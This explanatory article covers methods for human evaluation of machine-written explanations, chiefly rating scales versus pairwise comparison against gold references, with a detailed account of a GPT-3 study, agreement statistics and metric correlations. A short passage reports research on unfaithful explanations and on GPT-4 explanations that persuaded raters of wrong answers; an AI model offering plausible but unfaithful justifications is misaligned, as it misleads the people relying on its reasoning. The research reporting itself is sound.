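# Designing human evaluation of machine-generated explanations: rating scales and pairwise comparison against a gold reference

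## Explanations, gold references and the two ways of judging them

In human evaluation of machine-generated explanations, people judge how well a computer system has explained an answer. The systems are mostly language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. They can write free-text explanations, which say in a sentence or more of ordinary language why an answer or label is right. Other methods explain a model by highlighting the words or image regions that influenced it. Researchers usually collect judgments in one of two ways. With a rating scale, the rater scores each explanation on its own, using numbered points, yes/no questions or a continuous line. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two explanations for the same input side by side and says which is better, or that they tie. Often one of the two is a gold reference, which is an explanation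 the study treats as the standard and is usually written by a human.

CommonsenseQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, includes the question "What is the result of applying for job?" The correct answer is being employed, and the other options are anxiety and fear, increased workload, praise, and less sleep. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) print three explanations of the correct answer in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*. Online workers wrote the first two for the datasets CoS-E and ECQA, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the third.

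| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| CoS-E (human) | "being employed applying for job" |
| ECQA (human) | "Applying for a job is followed by attending interview which results in being employed." (A second sentence rules out the other options.) |
| GPT-3 (machine) | "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." |

The CoS-E text only rearranges words from the question and the answer. The ECQA text is in clumsy English but supplies a missing step, the interview. GPT-3's sentence reads well, but the only information it adds, that having a job is good, does little to show why the answer is right. Most readers will prefer one of the three, but they may not agree on which.

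### Three datasets of human explanations

For CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), Rajani, McCann and colleagues collected human explanations of CommonsenseQA answers to train models to write their own, as described in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). ECQA, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (2021), covers about 11,000 question-and-answer pairs from CommonsenseQA. Each pair has points for the right answer and against the wrong ones, along with a continuous explanation. e-SNLI adds crowdworkers' explanations to natural language inference, a task in which labels mark whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

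*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations average about 9 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the later version of CoS-E, 16 in e-SNLI and 64 in ECQA. ECQA's explanations are therefore about seven times as long as CoS-E's, although both datasets explain the same kind of question. The datasets also differ in quality, and CoS-E has a poor reputation, but researchers have used all three as gold references.

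The idea of a gold reference comes from machine translation. In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) describe it as a text that humans have marked as a correct solution to the task, and note that choosing one involves subjectivity. The idea works well enough for labels, where one option, such as "Being employed", is right and a majority vote can settle any doubt. Yao and colleagues point out that explanations differ from labels in this respect, because people can explain the same thing in different ways and all be correct.

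### Scoring by word overlap

Once a gold explanation exists, the easiest way to test a machine's explanation is to measure how similar the two are. BLEU, a score from translation research, counts the runs of one to four words that a text shares with its reference and penalizes texts that are too short. ROUGE is a related family of overlap counts. Narang, Raffel and colleagues used BLEU for both e-SNLI and CoS-E in *WT5?!* (2020), but cautioned that many CoS-E references were nonsensical.

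A correct explanation can also score badly against a good reference. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, give the example of the question "Is the girl happy?" with the answer "Yes". One correct explanation is "Because she has a big smile on her face". Another, which gives a different reason, is "Because her team just scored a goal". If the first is the gold reference, the second shares three words with it ("because", "her" and "a") but no sequence of two or more words. Accepting synonyms would not raise the score, since the smile is evidence of the girl's happiness and the goal is a cause of it. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, make the point more generally: valid explanations can differ in their reasoning as well as their wording.

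Clinciu and colleagues tested how well automatic scores agree with human ratings of explanations. They asked 85 people to explain three simple diagrams of causes and effects, then had other people rate the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. For each automatic score they computed a Spearman correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 when two measures put the explanations in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations with informativeness and clarity were 0.31 and 0.24 for BLEU on single words, and 0.13 and 0.10 for BLEU on runs of up to four words. The researchers had removed the most contested explanations from the corpus, so this was probably an easier test of the metrics than real use would be.

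One pair of explanations from that study illustrates the failure. Both describe a diagram in which harvest and subsidy determine a cost, and the cost determines whether someone buys. The first reads "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" and received median ratings of 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. The second describes the same relations in full sentences, with examples, and received 7 on both. Yet the first had the higher single-word BLEU score, 0.28 compared with 0.18.

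In the larger e-ViL study, Kayser and colleagues compared ten automatic scores with human judgments of 3,566 explanations from four models. The highest correlation was 0.293, for BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of word meaning instead of the words themselves. Clinciu and colleagues also found that meaning-based scores matched human judgments better than word-overlap scores did, with a top correlation of 0.39. Meaning-based scores are an improvement, but still a weak basis for deciding which of two explanations is better.

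*Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that, on ECQA questions, BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with human votes on grammar but disagreed with votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. People also approved a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores. Similarity to a reference seems to capture whether a text is well formed but to miss much of how well it explains.

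Researchers still sometimes use similarity scores as a substitute for human ratings of quality. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of evaluation practice, warned against conflating the two, but later that year *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) reported BLEU and BERTScore against human explanations, citing their use as a sign of how plausible an explanation would seem. A newer shortcut is to have a language model rate the explanations. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024), the model's ratings of informativeness and clarity had Spearman correlations with human ratings of between 0.50 and 0.85, depending on the dataset and the quality being rated. That is far better than word overlap, but measuring it required human ratings, so the design of the human study still matters.

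### One explanation under two designs

Wiegreffe and colleagues used both designs, so we can follow GPT-3's sentence about the job application through each. The wording of the questions is theirs.

| | Rating scale | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater sees | The question, the correct answer and GPT-3's explanation | The same question and answer, with GPT-3's explanation and the CoS-E one |
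| What the rater must decide | "Is the explanation acceptable?" | "Which explanation better explains the answer?" |
| Answer options | Yes or no | The first, the second, both equally good, or both equally bad |
| Data from one rater | A score for GPT-3's explanation | A win, tie or loss for GPT-3's explanation |

The shortest possible scale is yes/no. Clinciu and colleagues used seven points. Kayser and colleagues asked whether the explanation justifies the answer and offered four options, which they converted to numbers: yes (1), weak yes (2/3), weak no (1/3) and no (0). If three raters answered yes, weak yes and no, the explanation's score would be their average, about 0.56.

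In the pairwise design, raters vote for the explanation they prefer. For this question, all three preferred GPT-3's explanation to the CoS-E one, and two of the three preferred it to the ECQA one.

A score places an explanation on a scale, whereas a pairwise comparison shows only which of two explanations raters prefer. Raters unanimously preferred GPT-3's explanation to "being employed applying for job", but they may not have thought it was good, since almost any grammatical sentence might have won. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise judgments show only relative quality, and they ran the rating study to find out more. GPT-3's explanation also beat both human explanations for this question, but ranking the CoS-E and ECQA explanations against each other would require raters to compare them directly.

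Scores avoid both problems but have drawbacks of their own. When all explanations are rated on the same scale, any two can be compared, even if no rater saw them together. This holds only if "weak yes" means roughly the same thing to different raters. Averaging also requires equal steps between ratings, so that the difference between "no" and "weak no" is the same as the difference between "weak yes" and "yes". Clinciu and colleagues avoided this assumption by reporting medians, which depend only on the order of the ratings. Coarse scales also lose information that a comparison would capture, because two explanations that every rater finds acceptable get the same score even if every rater would prefer one of them.

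### Plausibility and faithfulness

In both designs, raters judge how good an explanation seems to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

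An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. GPT-3 received the job question with the correct answer already filled in, so its explanation could persuade raters without describing any choice the model had made. The researchers supplied the answer deliberately, as a control, because they had found it hard to get fair judgments of an explanation from people who disagreed with the answer. In other settings, plausible but unfaithful explanations are dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, such an explanation may be the worst possible kind.

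They also argue that human judgment cannot measure faithfulness, because a rater who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Ratings and preferences are therefore evidence about plausibility, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found that most evaluations of language models' explanations of themselves focus on plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still makes the same distinction and treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean something else, whether a text stays true to the user's input.

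### Agreement between raters

Because raters differ, studies of both kinds report how far they agree, and many do so with Krippendorff's alpha. Simple percentage agreement is misleading, since two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

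Take three raters who each say whether four explanations are acceptable.

| Explanation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Pairs of raters who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 0 of 3 |
| B | no | no | no | 0 of 3 |
| C | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 |
| D | no | yes | no | 2 of 3 |

Observed disagreement is 4 pairs out of 12, or 0.33. The chance figure comes from pooling all twelve answers, six yes and six no, regardless of which explanation each belongs to. Of the 66 possible pairs in this pool, 36 have one yes and one no, or 0.55. Alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.55, or about 0.39. On numbered scales, the calculation can also weigh each disagreement by its size, so that a 6 against a 7 counts much less than a 1 against a 7.

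Now suppose the raters had said yes every time except once. Agreement looks excellent, since only 2 of the 12 pairs, or one-sixth, disagree. But of the 66 pairs that could be drawn from all eleven yeses and one no, 11 are mixed. That is also one-sixth, so alpha is exactly 0. When nearly every answer is the same, alpha has almost no variation to work with, and a single dissenting vote can lower it sharply. Wiegreffe and colleagues found an alpha of −0.01 for the grammar of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, which raters almost always approved.

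Clinciu and colleagues follow a common convention in calling alpha values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair and from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate. Alpha for their own ratings was 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, even after they removed the explanations that split the raters most evenly. They had seen one person rate an explanation highly for clarity while another found it very unclear. A low alpha may reflect careless raters, a vague question or a real difference in what people want from an explanation, and a researcher cannot tell which from alpha alone.

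## A study that used both designs on the same explanations

The explanations of the job-application question come from a study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, who evaluated the same machine-written texts with both a pairwise comparison and a rating task. They released a first version in 2021 and published the study in July 2022 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They used GPT-3 as it stood in summer 2021, a version OpenAI scheduled for replacement in January 2024, so the results are out of date as evidence of what language models can do. The study is still a clear demonstration of the method, because the two designs gave very different impressions of the same texts and the published detail is enough to work out why.

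### How the study worked

Earlier systems learned to explain answers from thousands of human explanations. The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-3 could do so after seeing only a few. They took 250 test questions from CommonsenseQA and 250 sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset to which e-SNLI adds explanations. For each item, they gave GPT-3 a prompt with 8 to 24 worked examples, each with a question, its answer and an explanation. The prompt ended with the new question and its correct answer, and GPT-3 continued the text with an explanation. One SNLI item pairs "A dog carries an object in the snow" with the false claim that a dog is asleep in its dog house. GPT-3 wrote, "A dog cannot carry something while asleep."

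The researchers generated explanations from GPT-3 with greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next word, so each item had one explanation. For every item, they drew a new random set of worked examples from a pool of 115 so that the results would not depend on one unusually good prompt.

The raters worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had to pass a qualifying exam and earned about $15 an hour. Three raters judged each item, which gives 750 votes per comparison. These votes came from small groups of raters, with eight for CoS-E, eight for e-SNLI, and 17 for another comparison.

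The researchers discarded a rater's work and had other people redo it if the rater had finished implausibly fast or if removing the work substantially raised Krippendorff's alpha. The second rule filters out careless raters, but it can also remove a careful rater with unusual views, so the agreement figures below are partly a result of selection.

Raters saw the correct answer but not the wrong options, and were instructed to accept the answer even if they disagreed with it. In the comparison task, a rater who chose one explanation could also tick a box to mark the choice as close. This produced a five-point scale, from a clear preference for one text, through a tie, to a clear preference for the other. The results tables reduce the five points to three: a win for one side, a tie, or a win for the other.

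The instructions included worked examples that showed raters what to look for. One asks where a lantern is likely to be if it is not for sale, with the answer "house". The instructions describe an explanation about people keeping lanterns at home for their own use as better than "A house has lanterns", because only the first accounts for the lantern not being for sale. They also told raters to ignore minor mistakes in grammar and spelling.

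### Two rounds of comparison with human explanations

In the first round, the example explanations in GPT-3's prompt came from the same dataset as the human explanations it was compared with. GPT-3 won 44.8% of votes against CoS-E, 34.4% against ECQA and 24.8% against e-SNLI. At about the same time, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result using ratings in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*. GPT-3's explanations had an average plausibility of at most 51%, compared with 76% for human ones.

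Wiegreffe and colleagues then rewrote the explanations for all 115 examples themselves. The difference in quality could be large. For the question "A cat can't talk, but a cat can what?", with the answer "meow", the CoS-E explanation is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", while the researchers wrote that a cat can meow as a way to vocalize. GPT-3 did much better with the new examples in the prompt.

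| Human opponent | GPT-3 wins, first round | GPT-3 wins, second round | Ties, second round | Human wins, second round | Alpha, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% | 78.9% | 13.9% | 7.2% | 0.46 |
| ECQA | 34.4% | 45.7% | 9.7% | 44.5% | 0.43 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% | 40.7% | 9.7% | 49.6% | 0.22 |

These are shares of all votes, including ties. On ECQA the vote was 343 to 334, with 73 ties, which is practically a draw.

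A pairwise comparison of GPT-3's two sets of explanations confirmed that the prompt mattered. Raters preferred explanations prompted with the researchers' examples to those prompted with dataset examples, by 79.6% to 6.9% for CoS-E, 74.7% to 15.9% for ECQA, and 42.4% to 30.8% for e-SNLI. GPT-3 tended to imitate the examples in its prompt. The misspelled phrase "rivers flow trough valleys" occurs ten times among the CoS-E examples, and GPT-3 reproduced it.

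Humans contributed to both sides of the second round, so its result does not show that a machine alone matched or beat humans. GPT-3 learned from 115 explanations that specialists had written carefully, and its explanations were compared with ones that crowdworkers had produced in bulk. The first round better shows how GPT-3 compared with a dataset when it had only that dataset to learn from, and its explanations lost to those in both ECQA and e-SNLI.

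The second round also shows how much a win rate depends on the reference. The same 250 GPT-3 explanations for CommonsenseQA won 78.9% of votes against CoS-E but 45.7% against ECQA.

### Seven criteria, most of them yes/no questions

To find out why people voted as they did, the researchers had people rate both the human explanations and those GPT-3 wrote in the second round. They drew on psychological research into explanation to write the questions, then revised them three or four times, until agreement between raters was as high as they could get it.

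| Criterion | What the rater answers | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | "How factual is this statement?", with "need more information to judge" as one option | −1 if the rater needs more information, otherwise 1 |
| Factuality | The same question | −1 generally false, 0 sometimes or partially true, 1 generally true |
| Grammaticality | Is the statement grammatical? | −1 no, 1 yes |
| New information | Does the explanation add facts or reasoning that the question and answer lack? | −1 no, 1 yes |
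| Support for the label | Is the new information relevant to justifying the answer? | −1 no, 1 yes |
| Amount of information | How much information is there to justify the answer? | −1 not enough, 0 enough, 1 too much |
| Acceptability | Is the explanation acceptable? | Yes or no |

The paper calls its ratings Likert-scale ratings, but that term normally refers to graded answers such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five of the seven criteria have only two possible values, and the other two have three. A mean score on a yes/no criterion is therefore equivalent to a percentage. A mean of 0 means that half the answers were yes, and a mean of 0.5 means that three-quarters were.

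Raters judged factuality and grammar before they saw the question and answer that the statement was meant to explain, and they could not change these ratings later. This kept their opinion of the explanation from affecting their judgment of whether the statement was true. They then saw the question and answer and completed the remaining ratings. A separate run collected the acceptability ratings.

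The question about new information came from early trials, in which the researchers noticed that some explanations merely restated the question with the answer filled in. Such explanations are true and relevant but useless. They cite the cognitive scientist David Leake, who in 1991 distinguished an explanation's validity from its utility, meaning whether it gives people the information they need.

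The mean ratings were as follows. For the amount of information, 0 is the best score.

| Criterion | GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | CoS-E | ECQA | GPT-3, SNLI | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Factuality | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Grammaticality | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| New information | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Support for the label | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
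| Amount of information | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

GPT-3's sentences were almost always grammatical and mostly true, but they added new information much less often. Their mean of 0.1 for new information corresponds to about 55% yes answers, compared with 80% for ECQA.

On CommonsenseQA, raters scored label support only for explanations in which they had already found new information, so the averages leave out the emptiest ones. GPT-3's average of 0.5 covers 166 of its 250 explanations, while ECQA's 0.7 covers 219. The gap would probably be wider if every explanation counted. Raters answered the last question, about the amount of information, for only 113 of GPT-3's explanations, 174 of ECQA's and 42 of CoS-E's.

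For SNLI, the researchers changed the procedure so that raters judged label support every time. The drop from 0.5 on CommonsenseQA to −0.1 on SNLI therefore reflects both a change in the explanations and a change in when raters were asked about label support.

Agreement was also poor on the criteria where GPT-3 looked weakest. For new information, alpha was 0.09 on GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, 0.00 on ECQA's and −0.14 on e-SNLI's. Only CoS-E reached a moderate level, at 0.42. Label support varied even more, from 0.68 for CoS-E to −0.12 for e-SNLI. People may disagree about what counts as new when the subject is common knowledge, such as the fact that an interview comes between applying for a job and getting it. Averages over 250 explanations can be reliable despite considerable random disagreement, but these ratings are too unreliable to identify which individual explanations were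 empty.

Later work supports the general finding. *REV* (2022), which proposes an automatic measure of how much information an explanation adds, found that model explanations for CommonsenseQA generally supported the label but provided little new information, and that many CoS-E explanations were noisy or uninformative. Its human raters first judged whether an explanation justified the answer and, if it did, rated how much information it added on a four-level scale. *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (Mishra and Rahman, 2023) again found that crowdworkers preferred model explanations to human ones, this time with model explanations that drew on supplied knowledge. Raters mentioned the explanations' factuality, sufficiency and convincingness, but novelty and conciseness still needed improvement.

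### Preferred, but not always acceptable

GPT-3's explanations won 78.9% of the votes against those in CoS-E and lost 7.2%. Yet all three raters accepted only 46.3% of its CommonsenseQA explanations. On SNLI, where GPT-3 had come within nine points of the human explanations in the pairwise comparison, all three accepted only 31.5%. A reader who saw only the comparisons would probably expect much better explanations than the ratings indicate.

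Most of the difference comes from the weakness of CoS-E. Raters found only about a third of its explanations grammatical. When an explanation added new information, they usually found that it did not support the answer. A clear sentence from GPT-3 could beat these explanations even if it explained very little.

Some of the difference, however, comes from how the votes are counted. The win rate is based on individual votes, whereas the 46.3% figure includes only explanations that all three people accepted. If two yes votes out of three are enough, 77.9% of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations were acceptable, and 51.0% of its SNLI ones. On CommonsenseQA, 46.3% of explanations had three yes votes, 31.6% had two, and 22.1% had one or none, so between 67% and 75% of individual votes were yes, not far below the win rate against CoS-E. The same calculation for SNLI gives between 45% and 61%.

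The contrast between 78.9% and 46.3% is real, but it makes the designs look more different than they are. The same explanations tied with ECQA's, which is better evidence that beating CoS-E means little.

The ratings explain that draw. GPT-3 scored much higher on grammar and somewhat higher on factuality, and its explanations were about the right length. ECQA offered new information much more often and supported the answer better, but raters tended to find that it said too much. ECQA's explanations also argue against the other answer options, which the raters could not see, and Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put ECQA at a slight disadvantage. Readers could reasonably have chosen opposite sides depending on whether they wanted to learn something or wanted a clean sentence, and the 46-to-45 result does not show this.

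On SNLI, the results of the two designs agree more closely. The researchers describe the ratings of GPT-3's explanations and the human-written e-SNLI explanations as nearly identical, although the human explanations scored higher on label support (0.2 to −0.1). That difference could account for the human explanations' lead in the pairwise comparison, but the evidence is weak because raters barely agreed about label support on either set.

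### Which criteria went with acceptability

Raters agreed more on whether an explanation was "acceptable" than on most of the detailed criteria, even though the word is vague. Alpha was 0.34 to 0.41 for CommonsenseQA and 0.47 to 0.51 for SNLI. This encouraged the researchers to use acceptability to improve GPT-3's output, which also produced some evidence about what the word meant to raters.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then had GPT-3 write four more explanations for each item, this time with some randomness in the choice of words. These were worse on average, with all three raters accepting 25.1% of them on CommonsenseQA and 11.3% on SNLI. But all three raters accepted at least one of the five explanations for 79.5% of CommonsenseQA questions and 51.2% of SNLI items. To find those explanations, the researchers trained a smaller language model as a filter, using about 19,000 yes/no judgments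 for each task. They have released these judgments along with GPT-3's explanations and the templates for the rating tasks.

For these judgments, raters saw all five candidates on one screen and ticked the acceptable ones. This is formally a two-point rating task, but a mediocre explanation may well look better beside four bad ones than it would alone.

A version of the filter that was given the explanation without the question or answer picked a unanimously acceptable explanation for 47.3% of CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 30.6% for random choice and 59.9% for the full filter. Part of what raters accepted must therefore have been detectable from the explanation alone, and the researchers suggest that grammar and factuality played a role.

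The rest seems to have come from content. For 91 SNLI items, the filter chose a different explanation from GPT-3's original, and raters scored both in a new round. Mean acceptability rose from −0.5 to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. New information rose from 0.0 to 0.5 and label support from −0.2 to 0.5, while grammaticality fell from 0.9 to 0.7. The filter was trained only on acceptability judgments, so explanations that raters found acceptable also tended to add something relevant, even if they were somewhat less grammatical.

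With the filtered explanations, GPT-3's share of the vote rose to 93.5% against CoS-E and 70.1% against ECQA. Its share against e-SNLI hardly changed, at 43.2%, perhaps because the filter had replaced only 36.4% of the SNLI explanations. Most votes in the ECQA comparison went to GPT-3, but alpha was just 0.05, so raters showed almost no consistency about which questions were the exceptions.

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem of interpreting preferences. They compiled a list of twelve criteria, based partly on these, scored model explanations on each, and trained a statistical model to predict which of two explanations people had preferred. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors. The data came from mathematical and logical questions, where a wrong step can ruin an explanation,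 so the order of importance may differ for everyday knowledge. Language models supplied most of the scores, and three of the researchers supplied the human ones.

### Explanations for answers the model had not given

Wiegreffe and colleagues always gave GPT-3 the answer it had to explain. In an appendix, they report that GPT-3 could explain answers that differed from its own predictions equally well.

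They offer two possible reasons. The usual ways of extracting an answer from a language model are imperfect, so GPT-3 may have encoded knowledge that its prediction didn't reflect. It may also have stored facts that supported several of the options. This is likely for CommonsenseQA, where the wrong options are designed to be tempting and some are arguably right. Either way, an acceptable explanation for an answer was not evidence that GPT-3 would have predicted that answer. The researchers therefore called the explanations unreliable and advised against using them in real applications until the effect was better understood.

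They also worried that explanations of wrong answers could mislead people, and a later experiment supports this concern. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), GPT-4 wrote explanations in favor of the second-best answer to ECQA questions. Three raters scored how convincing that answer was before and after reading the explanation. The scores rose significantly even though the answers were wrong, and the raters considered the explanations fluent and factually correct.

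Mishra and Rahman found that explaining a model's wrong predictions reduced people's trust in its explanations, and they added a step that reviews each prediction before the model explains it.

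## Deciding what the study must show and on which criteria

A researcher has to decide what the study should show before choosing a design. In the GPT-3 study, the same explanations won most comparisons with CoS-E yet often failed to satisfy all three raters. Someone who wants to replace the CoS-E dataset needs the comparisons, while someone who wants to show the explanations to students needs the ratings. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) similarly distinguish choosing the best model from finding out how good it is. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, they find that current methods concentrate on choosing the best model.

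### Four claims and the designs that support them

Most studies of explanations aim at one of four claims.

| Claim | What can support it | What cannot | What the study must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanations are good enough to use | A rating scale | A pairwise comparison alone, since the winner may also be poor | A passing mark set in advance, and raters who resemble the intended readers |
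| System A explains better than system B | A pairwise comparison of A with B, or ratings of both by the same raters | Ratings from two separate studies, or wins over two different opponents | The same items for both systems, and a rule for ties |
| The system explains as well as a human | A pairwise comparison with human explanations, or ratings of both | Ratings of the system alone, or the mere absence of a significant difference | An account of who wrote the human explanations, and the largest gap that still counts as "as well" |
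| The explanations help someone do something | Neither design | Ratings of or votes for "helpfulness" | An experiment in which people do the task with and without the explanations |

The result for the first claim can depend on the passing mark, as it did for GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations. 46.3% were acceptable to all three raters, but 77.9% were acceptable to at least two. A researcher who sets the passing mark after seeing the data can therefore choose one that supports the conclusion they want.

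Equality with humans is harder to show than a difference, because a small study can easily miss a real gap. *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (Saha, Hase and colleagues, 2022) tested directly for similarity between explanations written by people and by a later version of GPT-3. For grammar, it tested whether the two win rates were within 10 points of each other, and the data supported this (p < 0.05). This is positive evidence of similarity, whereas failing to find a difference would not have been. The paper also reported the test for a 15-point margin, though naming a single margin beforehand would have been cleaner.

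The fourth claim concerns whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision, which the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls utility. A rater who calls an explanation helpful is only predicting that it would help, and testing that prediction takes a different kind of experiment.

### One overall question or several criteria

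A study can measure quality with a single overall question, a list of criteria, or both. With an overall question, raters weigh strengths and weaknesses themselves, so the study produces one clear result but no reasons for it. A list of criteria provides reasons, but it may omit something readers care about, and someone has to decide how much each criterion counts.

The ratings from the GPT-3 study suggest that an overall judgment is hard to predict from ratings on separate criteria. Wiegreffe and colleagues correlated acceptability with their other six criteria, and the correlations ranged from 0.05 for new information to 0.31 for grammar. Noise explains some of this weakness, since acceptability was rated in a separate run and raters often disagreed. Even so, a researcher who had measured only new information would have learned almost nothing about acceptability.

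In *e-ViL*, raters answered an overall question and then ticked any shortcomings they saw. The best of the four models, e-UG, had an average explanation score of 68.5 out of 100, compared with 59.2 to 62.8 for the others. The ticked shortcomings help to explain its lead. Raters found 15.9% of its explanations untrue to the image, against 20.4% to 25.0% for the other models, but about a quarter of its explanations failed to justify the answer, much the same as for the rest.

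### Three criteria for commonsense rules

Saha and colleagues used sentences from Winogrande, a dataset in which readers use common sense to fill in a blank. One sentence said that Katrina could afford a new car and Monica could not, since ___ had a high-paying job. The explanations had to be if-then rules about X and Y. A human wrote that someone with a high-paying job can afford expensive purchases, while GPT-3's rule covered only a new car. Both rules support the answer, Katrina, but the human's applies to more cases.

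Three raters judged each explanation on the following criteria. The last two columns give Krippendorff's alpha.

| Criterion | What raters judge | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Syntax and fluency, ignoring spelling mistakes | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Supportiveness | With the two options in place of X and Y, does the rule say why the answer is right? | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Generalizability | Does the rule apply to other cases with a different X and Y? | 0.45 | 0.37 |

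Agreement falls as the criteria require more judgment, but even the lowest value is well above most of those in the GPT-3 study. The fixed form of the explanations probably helped. The researchers chose it partly to make judgments less subjective, and it also kept writers from just repeating the answer. But it limits the results to short rules, and free-text explanations may behave differently.

Separate criteria were useful here because a single overall question would have mixed different results together. On easy items, GPT-3's explanations matched human ones on grammar and came close on supportiveness. On generalizability, human explanations had a net preference of 20 points (their share of wins minus their share of losses).

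### Five criteria for fact-checking explanations

Sun, Warren and colleagues worked with longer and less uniform texts in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025, published at the ACL conference in July 2026). Their method, CLUE, finds passages that agree or conflict across a claim and two pieces of evidence, then has a language model use them to explain its uncertainty about its verdict. The baseline was the same model without those passages.

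Twelve online participants judged 120 explanations of 40 claims. For each claim, they ranked three explanations, one from the baseline and one from each of two versions of CLUE. They ranked them separately on each of five criteria.

| Criterion | What the instructions told participants to look for |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Information that helps in evaluating the claim and the fact check |
| Coverage | Important information, with no important point missing |
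| Non-redundancy | Nothing redundant, repeated or irrelevant |
| Consistency | Nothing that contradicts the claim and the fact check |
| Overall quality | No definition; participants simply ranked the explanations |

In the body of the paper, the consistency criterion means that the explanation is logically consistent with the input, which includes the evidence, but participants were instructed to look for contradictions of the claim. When a claim is false, a good explanation will often cite evidence against it, so a participant who followed the instructions literally could rank that explanation last.

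Two of the three explanations came from versions of CLUE, so random ranking would have given CLUE about 67% of first places, twice the baseline's share. The two versions together took 67.8% for overall quality, which is indistinguishable from chance. On the other four criteria they were only about 5 to 10 points above chance, with the highest share, 76.2%, for non-redundancy. The paper describes these results as a consistent preference for CLUE, ranked first about twice as often as the baseline.

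Agreement was also poor. Sun and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), and 16 of the 20 values they report are below 0.1. The study is at most weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations. It cannot show that the explanations help fact-checkers, and the researchers say that showing this would require testing with professionals at work.

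### Vague names and unpublished questions

A criterion's name is an unreliable indication of what raters judged. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers on generated text and found 204 named qualities, which they reduced to 71 distinct criteria. Papers used the word "fluency" for 15 of these criteria.

"Informativeness" causes similar trouble for explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues noticed that earlier studies used the one term to cover whether an explanation adds something, whether the addition is relevant, and whether there is enough of it. GPT-3's sentence about the job application adds that being employed is a positive outcome. One rater could call that informative because the question doesn't mention it, and another could call it uninformative because it doesn't help justify the answer. Both ratings would fit the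 question as asked, so the GPT-3 study split the criterion into separate questions.

Readers could check for such problems if papers printed their questions, but most do not. In a survey by Howcroft and colleagues, 311 of 478 evaluation questions did not appear in their exact wording, 279 had no definition of the criterion, and 98 had no named criterion. Gehrmann and colleagues cite this survey as finding that 35% of papers shared their questions, but the 35% is a share of questions, not papers. They also cite a figure of 16% of papers from Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), who warn in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* that wording can also steer the answers. For instance, asking how much more fluent sentence A is than sentence B suggests that A is more fluent.

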